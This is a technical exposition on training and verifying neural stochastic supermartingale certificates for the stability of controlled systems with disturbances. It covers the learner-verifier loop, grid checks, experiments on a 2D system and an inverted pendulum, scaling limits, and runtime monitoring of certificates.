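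Other work makes certificates easier to find by weakening their conditions, which carries the same risk as the 2023 change. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, drop the requirement that V be nonnegative everywhere. They show that this is unsound without further restrictions by giving a program that halts with probability at most 1/2, even though V falls by 1 on average at every step. The average falls only because of increasingly rare jumps to increasingly negative values. They prove that the weaker condition is sound for polynomial certificates when the random inputs are bounded. On 170 synthetic programs, it raised the share that their tool could verify by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points.

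Reinforcement learning may offer another way to find certificates. It often estimates a value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ < 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting this function from its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), can yield a Streett supermartingale. For persistence, one of the paper's designs gives a reward of 1 at each step in states from which the system stays in X_s forever with probability 1. From every state outside X_s, the expected time to reach those states must be at most some number H.

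Abate and colleagues tested the idea on finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function exactly and check every state. On continuous states, a grid check would work only if the certificate fell by enough at each step to cover the check's margin. Their theorem guarantees a fall of only (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step outside X_s, which is about 0.000003 for γ = 0.9 and H = 100. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the guarantee to about 0.004, and the actual fall may be larger. Inside the closed set the certificate is exactly 0, so the strict test would fail there too. A verifier would again have to confirm separately that the system cannot leave.

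## How the controller is trained and checked, and what the experiments show

To find an sRSM, Ansaripour and colleagues extend the loop from 2022, in which a learner proposes networks and a verifier tests them. The loop now trains the controller along with the certificate, and the verifier tests two conditions instead of one. Multiplying an sRSM and its constants ε, M and δ by the same positive number gives another sRSM, so the algorithm can fix M = 1 without loss of generality.

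### Pre-training the controller

The algorithm first trains the controller alone with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a controller through many small updates. The reward is 1 for each step in X_s and 0 for each step outside. This stage only has to give the loop a good starting point and does not provide any proof.

In May 2022, Žikelić and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. They pre-trained controllers for the 2D system with different numbers of PPO iterations, each based on 30 simulated runs, and used ten random seeds per setting. They then looked for an RSM in two ways, with the controller's weights fixed and with the controller training further alongside the RSM. The table gives the number of successes out of ten:

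| PPO iterations | Controller fixed | Controller trained further |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

Joint training helped in 3 of the 40 runs, at most one per setting, which could be chance. The amount of pre-training mattered far more. In one failed run, after 20 iterations, the RSM condition held everywhere except one state in a corner of the state space. The training loss was already low because it averages over many states. To remove the last violation, both networks would have had to change across the whole state space, which gradient descent rarely achieves.

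The 2023 experiments also relied mostly on pre-training. Ansaripour and colleagues froze the controller's weights for the first three rounds of the loop because this made training more stable. The reported pendulum run took four rounds and the 2D run took five, so joint training took place only in the last round of the first and the last two rounds of the second. For the pendulum, they replaced the 0-or-1 reward with 1 − x₁² − 0.1x₂², which grows as the rod nears the upright position. The controller would probably have learned little from the 0-or-1 reward, because X_s fills about 98% of the state space in that experiment.

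### Training both networks

The last layer of V applies the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so V meets the first sRSM condition automatically. For the second condition, the learner draws 16 disturbances at each training state x, averages V over the 16 next states and computes

max{average − V(x) + 0.1, 0}.

The penalty for each training state is 0 once the estimated fall is at least 0.1, and the loss is the mean penalty over all training states. For the third condition, the learner samples 256 states outside X_s and penalizes the lowest value of V among them if it is below M + L_VΔ + 0.1, where Δ is the maximal step size under the current controller. The original preprint has L_V + Δ instead of the product L_VΔ. If the program also used the sum, training could use the wrong threshold, but the verifier would still reject a false certificate because it uses the product.

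Two other terms help training but don't enforce any condition. One favors certificates whose minimum lies in a central set, initially the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 0.2. The other penalizes large Lipschitz constants.

A small L_V matters more for an sRSM than for an RSM because, besides lowering the margin τK, it lowers the value that V must reach outside X_s. Requiring V to reach that value keeps S more than one maximal step inside X_s.

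The gap has to be wider in practice because the method computes L_V by multiplying bounds for the individual layers, which usually overestimates the true slope. If the true slope were a tenth of the computed bound, the gap would have to exceed ten maximal steps. In the 2D system, a step can be up to about 0.13 long and the state space is a square 1.4 wide, so a certificate with that gap would hardly fit.

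### Checking a candidate

Methods for systems without disturbances can often check the trained certificate with an off-the-shelf solver. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that such a solver would need a formula for the average of V if the disturbances were random, so the 2023 verifier keeps the grid and the cell-by-cell bounds from 2022.

V has to fall on average only where V ≥ M, so the verifier first selects the grid cells that contain such states. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound on V over each cell. It can safely skip a cell only if the upper bound is below M. However, the paper says that the verifier includes a cell whenever the lower bound is below M. Taken literally, this rule would skip cells whose lower bound is at least M, although V must fall on average everywhere in them.

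The pseudocode in the original preprint uses a different rule, which includes a cell if V ≥ M at one of its corners. This rule could miss a cell where V reaches M only in the interior. The correctness proof assumes that the verifier selects every cell it needs, so the wording is probably a slip, but the paper alone doesn't show which rule the program applied.

If V does not fall by more than τK at a selected grid point, the algorithm adds that point to the training set as a counterexample. The learner also discards training states where V is now below M, since the condition no longer applies to them. Once no counterexamples remain, the verifier checks the third condition, which involves no average. For every cell that contains points outside X_s, the lower bound on V must exceed M + L_VΔ. The smallest excess serves as δ. If this check fails, the learner trains again. If the loop runs out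 of time, the algorithm returns "unknown", and the system may or may not be stable.

A counterexample may also mean only that the grid is too coarse. Ansaripour and colleagues call a violation hard if V does not fall on average at all, rather than falling by less than the margin. When there are violations but no hard ones, the verifier retests the affected cells with half the mesh. From the fifth round on, it can also halve the mesh of the whole grid every second round if it has found no hard violation.

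The method can also certify an existing controller. The user then skips PPO and trains only V, and the verifier works as before.

### The 2023 experiments

The pendulum has the same equations as in 2022. The 2D system is

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.0196x₂ + 0.002u + 0.002ω₁

x₂′ = 0.98x₂ + 0.1u + 0.001ω₂,

with the action u clipped to lie between −1 and 1 and both disturbances between −1 and 1. The state spaces are squares, with |x₁| and |x₂| at most 0.7 for the 2D system and at most 3 for the pendulum.

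In each case, X_s is the whole square except for two small rectangles at opposite edges. For the 2D system, one rectangle has x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.7. For the pendulum, one has x₁ between 2.9 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 3. In both systems, the other rectangle is the first one's reflection through the origin. X_s covers about 97% of the 2D system's state space and 98% of the pendulum's. Staying in such a region is a weak requirement, since it still includes a rod at an angle of 2.8 radians, only 20 degrees from hanging straight down.

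The controller and V each had two hidden layers of 128 units. Ansaripour and colleagues also tested a modified loss, which replaces the target fall of 0.1 with τK, the margin that the verifier will demand. The loop found a valid sRSM in all four settings:

| System | Target fall in training | Rounds | Mesh τ | p | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0007 | 0.80 | 3,660 s |
| 2D system | τK | 7 | 0.0007 | 0.78 | 4,405 s |
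| Inverted pendulum | 0.1 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 7,004 s |
| Inverted pendulum | τK | 4 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 2,619 s |

The main results are in the first and last rows. The modified loss halved the number of rounds for the pendulum but raised it for the 2D system. The paper gives only one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance, but the size of the margin is a likely explanation.

The training penalizes Lipschitz constants above 4 for the controller and above 8 for V. At those thresholds, τK would be about 0.03 for the 2D system, so a fall of 0.1 is more than enough. For the pendulum, whose motor affects the state much more strongly, τK would be about 1.03. V could not fall that far from a state where it equals M = 1, so the verified networks must have had smaller constants. Their τK may well still have been above 0.1, in which case the original loss trained V to fall by too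 little.

These times are of little use for comparing how much computing time the new and old certificates require. The state space had an area of 0.5 in 2022, while the areas in 2023 are 1.96 and 36. The 2023 meshes are also finer, V has an additional hidden layer, and the runs include training the controller, which was fixed in 2022.

### What the runs verify

Because of the gap in Theorem 1, these runs verify the sRSM conditions but not stability. The upper bounds p on the probability that a single excursion leaves X_s are also loose, guaranteeing only a 20% chance that an excursion stays inside X_s for the 2D system and a 3% chance for the pendulum. Ansaripour and colleagues plot bounds on the expected stabilization time, but these come from Theorem 2, which has the same gap.

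The trained controllers may still stabilize both systems. The disturbance moves each state variable by at most about 0.005 per step, so a controller can easily overcome it. A simple rule solves the pendulum task as printed. It sets the torque to target a next angular velocity of −0.5x₁, which is always within the motor's limits. In the rectangles excluded from X_s, the rod is far from upright and not moving back toward it. Under this rule, a rod that is far from upright always moves back, so the system enters X_s in one step from any state.

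X_s is therefore closed under this controller, and the 2022 theorem would be enough to prove stability. Ansaripour and colleagues write that they modified both systems to violate closedness, but whether the pendulum violates it depends on the controller, and they do not show that it does under the trained one.

The 2D system is a better test because no controller can make its X_s closed. From x₁ = 0.595 and x₂ = 0.6, which is inside X_s, the next state lies in an excluded rectangle whatever the action and the disturbance. But X_s contains smaller sets that some controllers can make closed. One such controller is

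u = −(x₁ + 0.9996x₂)/0.102,

which makes the next value of x₁ + x₂ equal to 0.002ω₁ + 0.001ω₂, at most 0.003 in size. The set where |x₁| ≤ 0.11 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 0.003 is then closed. Within it, x₁ shrinks by about 1.96% per step, which at 0.11 is just enough to offset the disturbance and the remaining small terms.

So suitable closed sets exist for both benchmarks under hand-written controllers. The paper does not show that one exists for the trained networks, but the worst-case check on V could be used to look for one.

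### Beyond two dimensions

Both experiments used about 2,000 grid cells per axis, or about 4 million cells each. With the same number per axis, a system with four state variables would have 1.6 × 10¹³ cells. Even if the verifier could test 4 million cells per second, each round would take about 46 days.

Ansaripour and colleagues point out that the method's computation time grows only linearly with the size of the controller. The method can therefore handle networks as large as those common in reinforcement learning, and graphics cards can process many cells at once. But the growth is linear only if the mesh stays fixed. Larger networks tend to have larger computed Lipschitz constants, which raise K and require a finer mesh unless training keeps those constants small.

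The authors suggest non-uniform grids for future work. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use such grids for continuous-time systems, where random noise acts at every moment. They aim for a reach-avoid property, meaning that, with probability at least 95%, the system reaches a target before it enters an unsafe set.

They also combine training and checking. Their loss adds up the worst possible violation on each cell, computed from interval bounds, instead of using sampled states. When the loss reaches 0, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verification. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighboring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

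An earlier method for continuous-time systems, which trains first and checks afterwards, ran out of memory on a three-dimensional test system after creating 434,186 cells. The new method certified the same system with 7,319 cells in 640 seconds. For a five-dimensional version, it used 342,208 cells, about as many as a uniform grid with 13 cells per axis, but took almost 32 hours. These systems had no controller to train. The largest example with joint training of a controller was a three-dimensional model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours.

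The time still grows steeply, increasing 27-fold from four dimensions to five. The results also don't cover whether a system stays in a region, which is the part of the problem that the 2023 paper was about. The earlier continuous-time method can certify this, but only for a given controller, and its examples are two-dimensional. Kong and colleagues removed the code for this certification before making the comparison.

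For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the grid with random samples. They train the certificate in the usual way, then readjust its last layer so that the conditions hold at every sampled state. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then fail on at most about 0.013% of the state space, as weighted by the sampling distribution. This guarantee is weaker than a proof over the whole space, particularly for stability, because a system that runs forever may repeatedly visit even a tiny set where the conditions fail.

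### Monitoring a certificate in use

All these guarantees also depend on the model. If a real motor is weaker than the one modeled in f, or the disturbance is larger, V may no longer fall on average. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, developed a way to detect this from a single trajectory while the system runs. V may rise by chance, so one rise isn't enough to show a problem. Their monitor instead accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets that V will fall by less than it should.

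In their example, a robot moves toward a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target. Suppose that the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.3 after each slip and by 0.9 after each forward step. As long as slips have probability 1/4, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, the bound that Ansaripour and colleagues applied to V shows that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the robot runs. If slips became as likely as forward steps, the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 60 steps.

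Giacobbe and colleagues report that their monitors detect violations of a range of published certificates when the dynamics change. Giving more weight to recent observations and to those from nearby states helps when the violation occurs in only one part of the state space.

For an sRSM, such a monitor would test whether V still falls by ε on average where V ≥ M. It would not reveal the gap in Theorem 1, because V meets this condition in the one-dimensional counterexample. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit would therefore have at least a 99% chance of never raising an alarm, even though the system kept leaving X_s.
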